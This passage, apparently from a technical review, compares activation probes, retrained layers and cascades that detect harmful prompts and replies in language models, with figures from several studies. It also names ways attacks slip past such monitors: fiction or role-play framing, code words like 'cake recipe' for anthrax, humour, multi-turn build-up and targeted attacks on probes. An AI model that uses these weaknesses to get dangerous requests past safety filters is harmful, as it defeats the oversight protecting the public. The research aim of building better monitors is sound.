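For each prompt, the gradient of the first part with respect to $w$ is $(p_i - y_i)h_i$. A harmful prompt that the probe scores at 0.2 moves the weights towards its activations, scaled by 0.8, while one that already scores 0.99 has almost no effect. The last term penalises large weights. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues used a penalty 100 times as strong for probes trained on averages as for probes trained on a single token. They later applied the probes trained on averages to single tokens, whose scores vary much more than those of averages.

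Scoring a reply as the model writes it complicates training, because the label describes the whole exchange. Suppose that two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one goes on to something dangerous. A loss that treats all tokens equally pushes the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared opening. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues gave each token's loss $\ell$ a weight that grows with the probe's own score:

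$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t a_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the logit averaged over the last few tokens, and the researchers set $\tau$ to 1. A token with a logit of $-4$ then counts about a three-thousandth as much as one with a logit of 4. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore adds little to the loss, but a confident flag anywhere in a harmless exchange dominates it. On saved jailbreaks, this loss worked better than the running-maximum loss from Anthropic's first filters.

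The researchers labeled this probe's training data with a classifier they had fine-tuned from the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4. Training such a classifier for every new model would take a lot of compute, but the original yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the training exchanges did not improve the probe.

### Added questions and retrained layers

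The evidence that a prompt is harmful may be spread over many tokens. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) tried to collect it in one place with a suffix probe. They followed the prompt with a question about whether it contained harmful biological information and a warning that harmful content may be disguised as fiction or hidden behind code words, such as "cake recipe" for anthrax. The probe read the activations of the last token of this added text. The guarded model would give its answer right after that token, so its attention layers should have gathered the relevant evidence there.

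The guarded model has to process the added tokens separately from the reply, or the question would influence the answer to the user. The published question is about 100 words, or perhaps 130 tokens. At that length, the study's 3% overhead corresponds to a prompt of a little over 4,000 tokens.

A retrained layer is more powerful than a probe. The developer copies the last layer of the guarded model, or the last few, and trains the copy to classify. The earlier layers run only once, then the original last layers write the reply while the copies produce a verdict. Cunningham and colleagues trained the copies to answer the added question, as they did with their standalone classifiers. Training the guarded model itself instead might have damaged its other abilities and would have made the filter harder to update.

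A copied layer has far more weights than a probe. Its attention can combine information from different parts of the prompt, and its feed-forward network can respond to combinations of activations as well as to their sum. The researchers chose to copy the last layers because probes had worked consistently well up to the end of the model, so branching off late lost little information.

### Detection compared with separate classifiers

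The table shows how the four filters scored in 2025 against standalone classifiers from the same model family. Compute figures are shares of the guarded model's compute, and those marked with an asterisk are illustrative.

| Filter | Added compute | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1%* | Below a standalone classifier at 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1%* | Between classifiers at 2% and 9% |
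| Suffix probe | 3% | Between classifiers at 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | About level with a classifier at 25% |

The two better probes scored about the same, so adding the question gave a linear probe no advantage over a moving average. The retrained layer uses the same question and did far better. If the illustrative compute figures are roughly right, the question takes up most of that filter's compute, even though the layer provides most of its advantage over the probes. The study didn't test the layer without the question, so it's unclear whether a developer could drop the question and keep the gain.

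Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The scores stayed slightly below those of the fully retrained model and differed from each other no more than scores from training runs with the data in a different order. At the 1.25% per layer implied by the study, retraining 16 layers would raise the compute overhead from 4.25% to 23%.

Part of the retrained layer's advantage may come from earlier training rather than from reuse. The layer seems to have come from a model already trained as an assistant, while the smaller standalone classifiers started from models without that training.

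The retrained-layer filter's validation loss was as high as that of much smaller classifiers, so it would have looked like a failure by that measure. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on the last 100 batches of the training data, about 3,200 synthetic prompts that the filter had not yet trained on. The filter did better on unseen attacks, which they attribute to the larger model underneath.

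Two other effects could contribute. A classifier that can adjust all its weights may learn quirks of the synthetic prompts, which lowers its loss on other prompts from the same generator but doesn't help against real attackers. The loss also depends on how confident a filter is, while the detection score depends only on how it ranks prompts. A filter that gives every harmful prompt a 0.6 probability of being harmful and every harmless one 0.4 separates them perfectly, with a loss of 0.51. A filter that gives 0.99 and 0.01 separates them equally well, but its loss is 0.01. Whatever the cause, a developer choosing between designs needs validation data that includes kinds of attack absent from the training data.

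Anthropic's 2026 probe, on Claude Sonnet 4, came closer than the 2025 probes to matching a good standalone classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with two such classifiers, and it beat the smaller and almost matched the larger, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The 2025 probes each read a single layer and only the prompt, whereas the 2026 probe read every layer and both the prompt and the reply.

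The near-tie with Haiku 4.5 holds only for thresholds set on ordinary conversations. All three filters flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the standalone classifiers did, though the paper doesn't report how many more. If the researchers had set the thresholds on scientific questions instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and missed more attacks.

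The choice of attacks may also have favoured the probe. The red-teamers had been trying to get past standalone classifiers, so their best attacks exploited the weaknesses of such classifiers. New standalone classifiers trained in a similar way could share some of those weaknesses, while a probe might not. The test also cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't cover attacks that depend on very long text.

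Researchers outside Anthropic found similar results on a related task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, including ordinary requests for medical advice. They used GPT-4o to write the training conversations and to label the test sets, which come from six outside sources. The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

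The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But the fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model was a weak baseline, since it generalised worse than the 8-billion one, possibly because the researchers had not found good training settings for it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. A prompted 8-billion-parameter model also detected more than the probes at that rate, despite its lower AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They think probes are better used as first filters, which can tolerate many more false alarms.

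Probes can improve quickly with examples from the service they will monitor. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the same sources as the test data noticeably raised the average AUROC, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The fine-tuned language models might have improved too, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't test this.

More complex filters can also run on the guarded model's activations. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of these filters from Alibaba. For each token, they combine the activations of three layers, using weights that depend on the token, and estimate the probability of harm in 29 categories. The simplest version scores each token using only that token's activations. The others also keep a running summary of earlier tokens, using either moving averages or a small recurrent network, which updates a stored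 state at every token.

The table compares two of these filters with two standalone 8-billion-parameter classifiers. The F1 columns show averages over public test sets. The third column shows how many harmless prompts each filter flagged in two over-refusal tests, XSTest and OR-Bench.

| Filter | F1, prompts | F1, replies | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts flagged | WildChat prompts flagged |
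|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, recurrent, on Qwen3.5-9B | 0.836 | 0.860 | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| PGuard, moving averages, on Qwen3-8B | 0.827 | 0.858 | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.834 | 0.830 | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.833 | 0.881 | 4.0% | 10.3% |

Reuse seems to lower F1 only slightly. But the PGuard version with the higher F1 on prompts flags almost twice as many harmless but suspicious-looking prompts as Qwen3Guard-Stream, and more than three times as many as YuFeng-XGuard. All four filters flag 70 to 100 times as much of WildChat as Anthropic allowed in its tests. Their categories are much broader, including insults and risky financial advice, so some of those flags may be correct, but the results don't show how PGuard would perform at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

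Adding memory of earlier tokens improved detection in replies but not on dangerous science and cyberattacks. On Qwen3.5-9B, the simplest PGuard version had an average F1 of 0.833 on tests of these subjects, compared with 0.789 and 0.773 for the two that keep a running summary. All of these versions did poorly on the biology questions in WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, where the simplest version scored 0.546 and the moving-average version 0.245. The standalone classifiers scored 0.21 or lower.

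### Operation counts and measured overhead

McKenzie and colleagues claim that probes save six orders of magnitude in compute. Their main probe has two learned vectors, each with one weight for each of the 8,192 activations in the layer. One vector decides how much each token counts and the other scores it:

$$z = \sum_t a_t\,\theta_v^\top h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\theta_q^\top h_t}}{\sum_s e^{\theta_q^\top h_s}}.$$

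The paper counts $2 \times 8{,}192 = 16{,}384$ operations per token for two vectors, but for the language models it counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. By that rule, the two vectors need $4 \times 8{,}192 = 32{,}768$ operations per token. The table shows the savings under both counts, calculated from the paper's compute formulas without the small term for attention.

| Separate model | Operations per token | Saving with the published probe count | Saving with the corrected count |
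|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 billion | 120,000-fold | 61,000-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | 980,000-fold | 490,000-fold |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 billion | 1.5 million-fold | 740,000-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion | 8.5 million-fold | 4.3 million-fold |

The factor of a million thus applies to comparisons with medium-sized classifiers, and the correction doesn't change it much. A more important assumption is that the activations require no extra computation because Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user. If a developer had to run that model just to obtain them, computing the first 31 of its 80 layers would take about 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as the 8-billion-parameter classifier needs.

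The saving relative to the 70-billion-parameter model also depends on the prompted copy having to reread the whole conversation. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that asking the running model a question at the end, as a suffix probe does, might avoid most of that work, but they didn't test whether this approach would be as accurate.

Reducing a filter's operations doesn't necessarily reduce server time in the same proportion. Lin and colleagues measured the filter's effect on a server running SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, using prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and 512-token replies. On Qwen3.5-9B, the simplest version of the filter has 0.06 gibibytes of weights. If each weight takes two bytes and is used once per token, the filter adds about 0.4% to the model's operations. Before any optimisation, it lowered the server's output by 2.4%.

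Most of the extra loss came from launching many small calculations separately on the graphics processor and from the model sometimes waiting while the server copied scores out. Lin and colleagues merged the small calculations, copied scores in the background and computed a score only every ten tokens. With 4,096-token prompts, these changes cut the loss from 2.4–3.7% to 0.2–1.2% for the simplest version, and from 3.3–5.3% to 0.9–2.0% for the versions with a running summary.

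Measurement noise accounts for some of these differences. In another set of runs, adding the simplest version to a 35-billion-parameter model appeared to raise its output by almost 1%, which a filter can't do. These measurements used only eight requests at a time. With the server fully loaded, the recurrent version's overhead on text was 3.6%.

The overhead figures may also leave out part of the effect of the filter's memory use. On Qwen3.5-9B, the moving-average version needs up to 2.7 gibibytes of working space on each processor. Lin and colleagues made room for it by lowering the share of memory reserved for the model and its stored text from 90% to 80%. They made the same change for the model without a filter, but a busy server without the filter could use that memory to handle more requests at once.

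Filters that reuse the guarded model's activations have measured costs far below those of a second model. Under full load, serving a separate guard model raised the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the guarded model alone. Earlier filters that reuse activations added 4% to 18%. The advantage can persist with very large guarded models, because many of them use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest model tested has 122 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion per token, so a standalone classifier with 8 billion would still add about 80% to its operations.

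### Access, updates and shared blind spots

These filters need the guarded model's activations. Access to the weights isn't always enough, because the serving software must also pass the activations to the filter while the model is replying. PGuard does this in SGLang without changing SGLang's own code. Lin and colleagues were still working on support for vLLM, another widely used serving program, when they published their results.

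A probe or retrained layer also works with only one version of the guarded model. PGuard needs its layers selected again and new training for each model, even within the same family. Checking that the new filter still catches attacks takes longer than training it, especially if people have to red-team it again. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on one graphics processor to train a probe on saved activations, and storing their data (about 414 gigabytes) cost less than 10 dollars a month.

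The most serious concern is that the filter may fail on the same attacks as the guarded model. Lin and colleagues warn that harmful requests hidden in deep role-play or fiction may leave too little trace in the activations for PGuard to detect. McKenzie and colleagues found possible examples among about 100 prompts written to test the limits of their probe. Humour sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes request, and they suggest the monitored model itself may be misreading the user's intent. A request for instructions on harassing people in the street scored lower when it followed a request for a travel plan.

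Other mistakes may have more to do with the probe's training. The probe flagged a harmless question about taking a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A linear probe can learn to rely on such words even if the guarded model represents the whole sentence correctly.

Reuse may also help against disguised requests. To give a useful answer to a question written in a cipher, the guarded model has to recover the question in some form, which a probe can then read. But a model can represent what a request means without representing it as harmful, so a probe could still miss it.

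Anthropic also claims in its 2026 announcement that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations, but it describes no experiment that tests this directly. Cunningham and colleagues had warned in their 2025 study that probes might do worse than standalone classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bailey and colleagues as evidence that targeted attacks can defeat probes, though such attacks often require access to the model's weights. Users of a commercial service normally lack that access and have to find attacks by trial and error.

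Anthropic also replies that probes and standalone classifiers make different mistakes, so a system can use one to cover for the other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier ranked the red-team exchanges less similarly than the two standalone classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe picks up information that the standalone classifiers miss. But the comparison covers the ranking of all the exchanges, so it doesn't show how often the probe and the classifier missed the same attack.

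## Which layers and tokens a probe reads

How well a probe detects misuse depends on which of the guarded model's activations it reads. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 62,000 activation vectors. The developer has to choose which layers to use and how to combine the token scores into one decision.

### One layer or all of them

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 end to end. Because the probe is linear, its logit for token $t$ is a sum with one contribution from each layer $\ell$:

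$$z_t = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell^\top h_t^{(\ell)}.$$

Training adjusts the weights of all layers together, so one layer's contribution can correct another's. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the red-team attacks got past this probe. Probes on fewer layers consistently did worse, though their results appear only in a plot.

Other researchers have read a single layer, at various depths. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the layer halfway through the model. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used layer 48 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. Kramár and colleagues didn't test a probe on all layers, so their results don't show how much detection they gave up by using only one.

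Even a linear probe that reads all layers adds almost nothing to the guarded model's operations, so compute is not a strong reason to prefer one layer. Storage during training matters more. For a 900,000-token prompt on Gemma 3 27B, the activations from one layer take up about 9.7 gigabytes at two bytes per value, and those from all 62 layers would take up about 600 gigabytes.

DeepMind's team saved activations from one layer, which let it try thousands of probe designs. Anthropic's team recomputed its activations and trained several probes on them at the same time. Perhaps as a result, DeepMind's work is more informative about how to combine tokens, and Anthropic's about how many layers to read. Kramár and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

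### Weighting and selecting layers

A filter can also use every layer without reading all of its activations. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, describe such a filter, called SIREN. They average each layer's activations over all tokens and train a separate linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. In each layer, they keep the activations with the largest weights, just enough of them to make up a chosen share of the layer's total weight. They then multiply the kept activations by a number that depends on how well the layer's own probe did on validation data:

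$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}.$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the F1 score of the probe on layer $\ell$. The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0, which removes it. A small neural network classifies the result.

On Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the best single-layer probes read the middle of the model and averaged an F1 of about 79 on seven public test sets. SIREN scored 86.7, but it also replaces the linear probe with a neural network, which can respond to combinations of activations. Jiao and colleagues compare it only with single-layer linear probes, so the additional layers may account for only part of the roughly eight-point gain.

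The layer weights themselves contribute little. Compared with equal weights, they raised the average F1 from 84.3 to 85.6 on Qwen3-0.6B and from 84.4 to 85.7 on Llama-3.2-1B. Almost half of each gain came from one test set, and the average gain on the other six was about 0.8 points. The neural network can learn to rescale its inputs, which may be why setting the weights in advance makes little difference.

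Most of the useful information was in a small share of the activations. Llama-3.2-1B has about 32,700 activations across its layers. SIREN scored 84.0 with 571 of them, 85.8 with 4,214, and 85.7 with all of them.

SIREN also outscored the Qwen3Guard classifier of the same size, 86.7 to 83.4, but Jiao and colleagues had trained SIREN on examples from the same seven collections. Their estimate of its compute savings is less convincing. They calculate that a classifier of the same size that writes a four-token verdict needs about four times as much compute, but with caching, which they assume, four more tokens add only about 4% to the work of reading a 100-token text. SIREN saves far more when it runs on the guarded model itself, because it then needs no forward pass of its own.

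*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects which layers to read for each token of the reply. A small network called a router takes a summary of the prompt and the reply's tokens so far, as they enter the model's first layer. It scores every layer and selects the top four. One recurrent network then reads the selected layers in order of depth, and another carries the evidence from token to token. The guarded model still runs all its layers, so the router reduces computation only in the filter.

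One experiment on Qwen3-8B compared probes that read different numbers of layers, using one set of replies. The main measure, streaming F1, counts a reply as flagged if its score crosses the threshold at any token. Streaming F1 was 91.9 with one layer, 93.2 with two, 93.6 with four and 93.2 with nine. All the results for two to nine layers were within 0.7 points of each other, and each came from a single training run, so four layers may not really be better than two.

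The evidence for choosing layers adaptively is weak. When Wei and colleagues added the router to a simple network with about as many parameters as the full filter, streaming F1 rose only from 86.05 to 86.09. The recurrent networks raised it to 87.51, and a change in the training labels raised it to 93.58. The comparison doesn't include the complete system with a fixed set of layers, so it doesn't show whether the router helps once the other parts are in place.

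The filter also slows the model down by a larger percentage than it adds in parameters. It has 15.6 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as the guarded model. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token reply, it raised the total time from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, an increase of 12.4%, or 2.33 milliseconds per token. This was measured with one request at a time, and the percentage could be different on a busy server.

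### From token scores to one decision

A probe computes a score for each token, but the filter needs one score for the whole text. The table gives five ways to combine the scores of $n$ tokens.

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_j$ |
| Exponential moving average | $\max_j e_j$, where $e_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)e_{j-1}$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_j v_j \,/\, \sum_j a_j$ |
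| Maximum per head | $\max_j v_j$ |
| Maximum of rolling averages | $\max_t \left(\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j v_j \,/\, \sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j\right)$ |

In the first two rules, $s_j$ is a linear probe's score for token $j$. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the second rule in a 2025 study and set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the scores of the latest four tokens receive 94% of the weight in the average.

DeepMind's versions of the other three rules first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, whose output is $y_j$. They then compute a value $v_j = v^\top y_j$ and a weight $a_j = e^{q^\top y_j}$, where $v$ and $q$ are learned. Each pair of $v$ and $q$ is called a head. The table gives the formulas for one head, but most of DeepMind's probes have ten heads and add up their results. The rolling averages cover $w = 10$ tokens.

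The mean works badly when a short harmful passage is surrounded by a lot of harmless text. Suppose a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −4. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the mean is −2.4, clearly higher than the −4 of a harmless prompt. If it has 10,000 tokens, the mean is −3.98, and a threshold low enough to catch it would probably also flag a great many harmless prompts.

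With attention, this problem appears only in longer prompts. If each harmful token has 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful passage makes up 97% of the weighted average in the 100-token prompt, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

Using the maximum token score lets a filter detect a harmful passage in a text of any length, but it also makes the filter more likely to flag harmless texts as they get longer. Suppose that harmless tokens have normally distributed scores with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the filter flags a text if any token scores above 0. About one harmless token in 32,000 will score above 0. If the scores are independent, the filter flags 0.3% of harmless texts with 100 tokens, 27% of those with 10,000, and practically all of those with 900,000.

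Averaging over a few tokens before taking the maximum reduces both problems. An average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, so harmless text would almost never reach 0, while the harmful passage still reaches 4. In real text, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so averaging removes less noise than in this example.

### Results on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on prompts made up mostly of code. For each request, they had Gemini recall related code repositories and filled the prompt with their contents. In the attack set, the harmful request appeared before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

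The table shows how the probes did on short and very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained all but the last probe without long prompts and chose each threshold on validation data to minimise their weighted error.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, very long | False positives, short ordinary | False positives, very long ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
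| Exponential moving average (linear) | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum per head | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum of rolling averages (selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Best design from automated search | 9.74% | 4.76% | 0.1% | 1.72% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

On short prompts, the differences were modest. On long ones, the mean and attention probes missed most attacks, while the moving average and the maximum per head caught nearly all of them but flagged many harmless prompts. The rolling averages avoided both failures. The results show that the attention probe's problem with long prompts was missed attacks, although Kramár and colleagues describe it in the text of their paper as too many false alarms.

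Most of these rates are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, of which the mean probe missed 229 and the selected probe missed seven. That difference is too large to doubt, but the selected probe missed only three more attacks than the moving average, so the difference between those two is less certain.

The probes in the first two rows are trained the same way, but the moving-average probe applies a different rule from the mean probe at the time of use. Changing only this rule cut the misses on long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%, but the added false positives raised the overall weighted error from 6.18% to 8.63%.

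Changing the rule for combining tokens after training can also make a probe flag more harmless prompts. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention and then used the maximum per head, it flagged 44% of the long ordinary prompts. Training with the maximum as well reduced this to 7.76%, but doubling the number of heads from 10 to 20 raised it to 82%. Each head takes its own maximum, possibly from a different part of the text, so every additional head is another chance for a long harmless prompt to produce a high value.

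The comparison may be unfair to linear probes. In a separate test on public data, DeepMind's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, reached about 0.95. Kramár and colleagues think this is because they tuned their training settings for probes with far more parameters. The same settings may have held back the linear probes in the table. But those settings don't explain the jump from 14% to 99% missed attacks, which is what dilution would produce.

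The advantage of a maximum also depends on the type of text. In the same public tests, where training and test texts came from the same sources, the attention probe did slightly better than the rolling averages (a median AUROC of 0.983 against 0.979). *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the mean and the maximum in a different task, detecting false statements in a model's answers. On Mistral-Nemo, raising the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the maximum's lead over the mean from 8.1 to 12.1 AUC points. The lead stayed at about one point on an 8-billion-parameter model, but that model's answers only doubled in length, while Mistral-Nemo's almost quadrupled.

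DeepMind's long attacks surround one harmful request with harmless code, which suits a rule that looks for the worst short passage. Attacks that build up over several turns may have no short harmful passage. The selected probe missed 26% of these attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The moving average missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations written to resemble such attacks.

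Training on long prompts is the alternative to a better rule. The attention probe trained this way had the lowest weighted error of any probe (2.38%, against 2.64% for the selected one), so an attention probe can work on long text if its training data include it. But training took 22 times as much compute, and the 0.26-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in these measurements.

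### An automated search for probe designs

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to look for better probe designs. AlphaEvolve has a language model modify a program, tests the results, and uses the best ones as examples for the next round. Starting from a simple attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

Early in the run, the search rediscovered the maximum per head, but combined the heads with learned weights instead of a plain sum. The best design from the end of the run takes the highest and lowest value of each feature over all tokens. It also multiplies each feature by a learned gate, which can reduce its value for some tokens. Training penalises large weights and overlap between features.

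Some of the apparent progress was luck, because a search that keeps the best results also keeps lucky training runs. The researchers reduced this effect by training each design several times. They report that the search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible performance. In the final comparison, the weighted error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. They acknowledge that this improvement is smaller than the search had suggested.

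The search also had an advantage on long prompts because it was set up to reduce errors that included missed attacks on them, even though it trained its probes only on short prompts. The design it found is therefore weaker evidence that a probe can generalise to long text without any long examples. Its weighted error was no lower than that of the rolling averages, which the researchers had designed themselves.

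### Updating the score as text arrives

A filter that scores a reply during generation needs a new result after every token. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, recomputing an attention average from the beginning each time would take 500,500 terms, but Kramár and colleagues show how to reduce this to 1,000.

After $n$ tokens, let $Z_n$ be the sum of the weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and let $A_n$ be the weighted average of the values. When the next token arrives, the filter computes

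$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + a_{n+1}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{a_{n+1}}{Z_{n+1}}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n).$$

Each new token moves the average a fraction of the distance towards that token's value, and the fraction is the token's share of the total weight. The filter needs to store only $A_n$ and $Z_n$ for each head.

Because the weights are exponentials, their sum can become too large for the computer to represent. The filter avoids this by storing the logarithm of $Z_n$. The method relies on a fixed $q$. In a language model's own attention layers, each new token has a different $q$, so the model has to compare the new $q$ with all the earlier tokens again.

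The maximum of rolling averages is also simple to update, because the filter stores the weights and values of the last ten tokens and the highest average so far. The maximum never falls as more text arrives, while an attention average can fall back below the threshold when harmless text follows a harmful passage.

### Training a probe to score unfinished replies

A probe that works on complete replies can still raise false alarms on unfinished ones. SIREN scores an unfinished reply by averaging the activations of the tokens so far, and Jiao and colleagues found that it caught more harmful text than the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. But Wei and colleagues found that, on one set of replies from Qwen3-8B, SIREN's F1 score fell from 78.9 when only the last token's score counted to 55.9 when a flag at any token counted.

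The drop must come from false alarms, because checking the earlier tokens as well as the last can only add flags. An average over the first few tokens is noisy, which may explain why harmless replies crossed the threshold early. The problem varied between models and test sets. On another set, the score fell by 12 points with Qwen3-8B but by less than one point with Llama-3.1-8B.

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training of their probe to address this problem. First, they averaged the logits over the last $M = 16$ tokens before computing the loss:

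$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

A single token with a logit of 12 among 15 tokens at −4 then gives an average of −3. The probe has to detect signs of harm in several neighbouring tokens before the average becomes positive.

The second change was the softmax-weighted loss, which keeps the harmless opening of a harmful exchange from dominating the training. Suppose a harmful exchange has a harmless opening of 300 positions, which the probe correctly scores at −4, and a harmful passage of 50 positions, which it correctly scores at 4. With equal weights, the average loss is 3.4, almost all of it from the opening, so training would push the probe to flag harmless text. With softmax weights, the opening has only 0.2% of the total weight, and the loss is 0.03.

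In a harmless exchange where one of 350 positions has an average logit of 4 and the rest are at −4, that one position has about 90% of the weight. This weighting suits a live filter, where a single false alarm can stop a reply. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because it would also penalise confident negative scores in the harmless opening.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes on saved jailbreaks. Each change alone helped the probe catch more attacks, and the two together worked best. Detection improved as the averaging window grew to about 16 tokens and got worse with much longer windows, probably because a long window dilutes a short harmful passage, as a mean does.

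The combination also outperformed a loss that uses the running maximum from the start of training. With that loss, each weight update depends only on the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult.

In deployment, the probe replaces the 16-token sliding average with an exponential moving average, so that the server stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers did not try training with the exponential average, as they found that the sliding average worked well and was easy to implement.

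ADTGuard deals with the harmless opening by changing the labels instead of the weights. In the first pass through the training data, every token of a harmful reply has the label 1. In later passes, the label for token $t$ is

$$q_t = \beta + (1-\beta)\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the share of the total rise in the filter's risk score that had occurred by that token in the previous pass. Wei and colleagues lower $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and then to 0 for the last two passes. With $\beta = 0.25$, a token by which only 10% of the rise has occurred gets a label of 0.325. The filter thus estimates where the harm begins without anyone having to mark the place.

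With the label kept at 1 for all tokens of harmful replies throughout training, the filter raised 137 false alarms and missed 10 harmful replies. With the changing labels, it raised 38 false alarms and missed 31. Streaming F1 rose from 87.7 to 93.6, but part of the drop in false alarms came from a trade-off with detection. Both versions used a threshold of 0.5, so the comparison doesn't show how many harmful replies each would catch at the same false positive rate.

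## Cascades and ensembles of cheap and expensive classifiers

Almost all traffic is harmless, and even a weak classifier can clear most of it correctly. A cascade therefore checks all traffic with a first stage that uses little compute, and sends only the cases that stage escalates to a second stage that uses more. An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers on the same text. Anthropic's latest filter uses both methods.

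### What a cascade costs

Let $C_1$ be the cost of running the first stage on all traffic, $C_2$ the cost of running the second stage on all traffic, and $f$ the escalation rate, the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. The total cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

Cunningham and colleagues used this formula in their 2025 study of prompt filters. They measured $f$ on harmless prompts alone because harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic. Their second stage was always a classifier as large as the guarded model, so escalating another 1% of prompts adds 1% of the guarded model's compute to the total. The table applies the formula to their compute figures, given as shares of the guarded model's compute. Figures marked with an asterisk are illustrative.

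| First stage | Its own cost | Total cost at 5% escalation | Traffic it can escalate on a 5% budget | Traffic it can escalate on a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1%* | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Smallest standalone classifier | 0.6% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Next larger classifier | 2% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | 9.25% | 0.75% | 5.75% |
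| Medium standalone classifier | 9% | 14% | none | 1% |

On a 5% budget, the retrained layer uses most of the compute before the second stage runs. This leaves enough to escalate only 0.75% of harmless traffic, compared with 4.9% for the probe. To match the probe, the layer would have to catch as many attacks at that lower escalation rate. On a 10% budget, its disadvantage is much smaller, and its better detection can make up for it.

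The moving-average probe was the best first stage when total compute was below 5%, while the retrained layer generally did better when more compute was available. Both reduced compute more than tenfold relative to a full-size classifier, without a significant loss of detection. The small standalone classifiers were worse first stages than either.

Whether the layer is worthwhile depends on the size of the second stage. The layer uses 4.15 points more compute than the probe. With a full-size second stage, it makes up for this if it escalates 4.15 percentage points less of the traffic while catching as many attacks. If the second stage uses only 25% as much compute as the guarded model, the layer has to escalate 16.6 percentage points less, which is impossible if the probe escalates only 10% of the traffic. The probe therefore becomes more attractive as second stages get smaller.

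The probe's advantage is probably larger on real traffic than in the study's test. A first stage would escalate ordinary prompts less often than the suspicious-looking ones from OR-Bench, so its own compute would make up more of the total.

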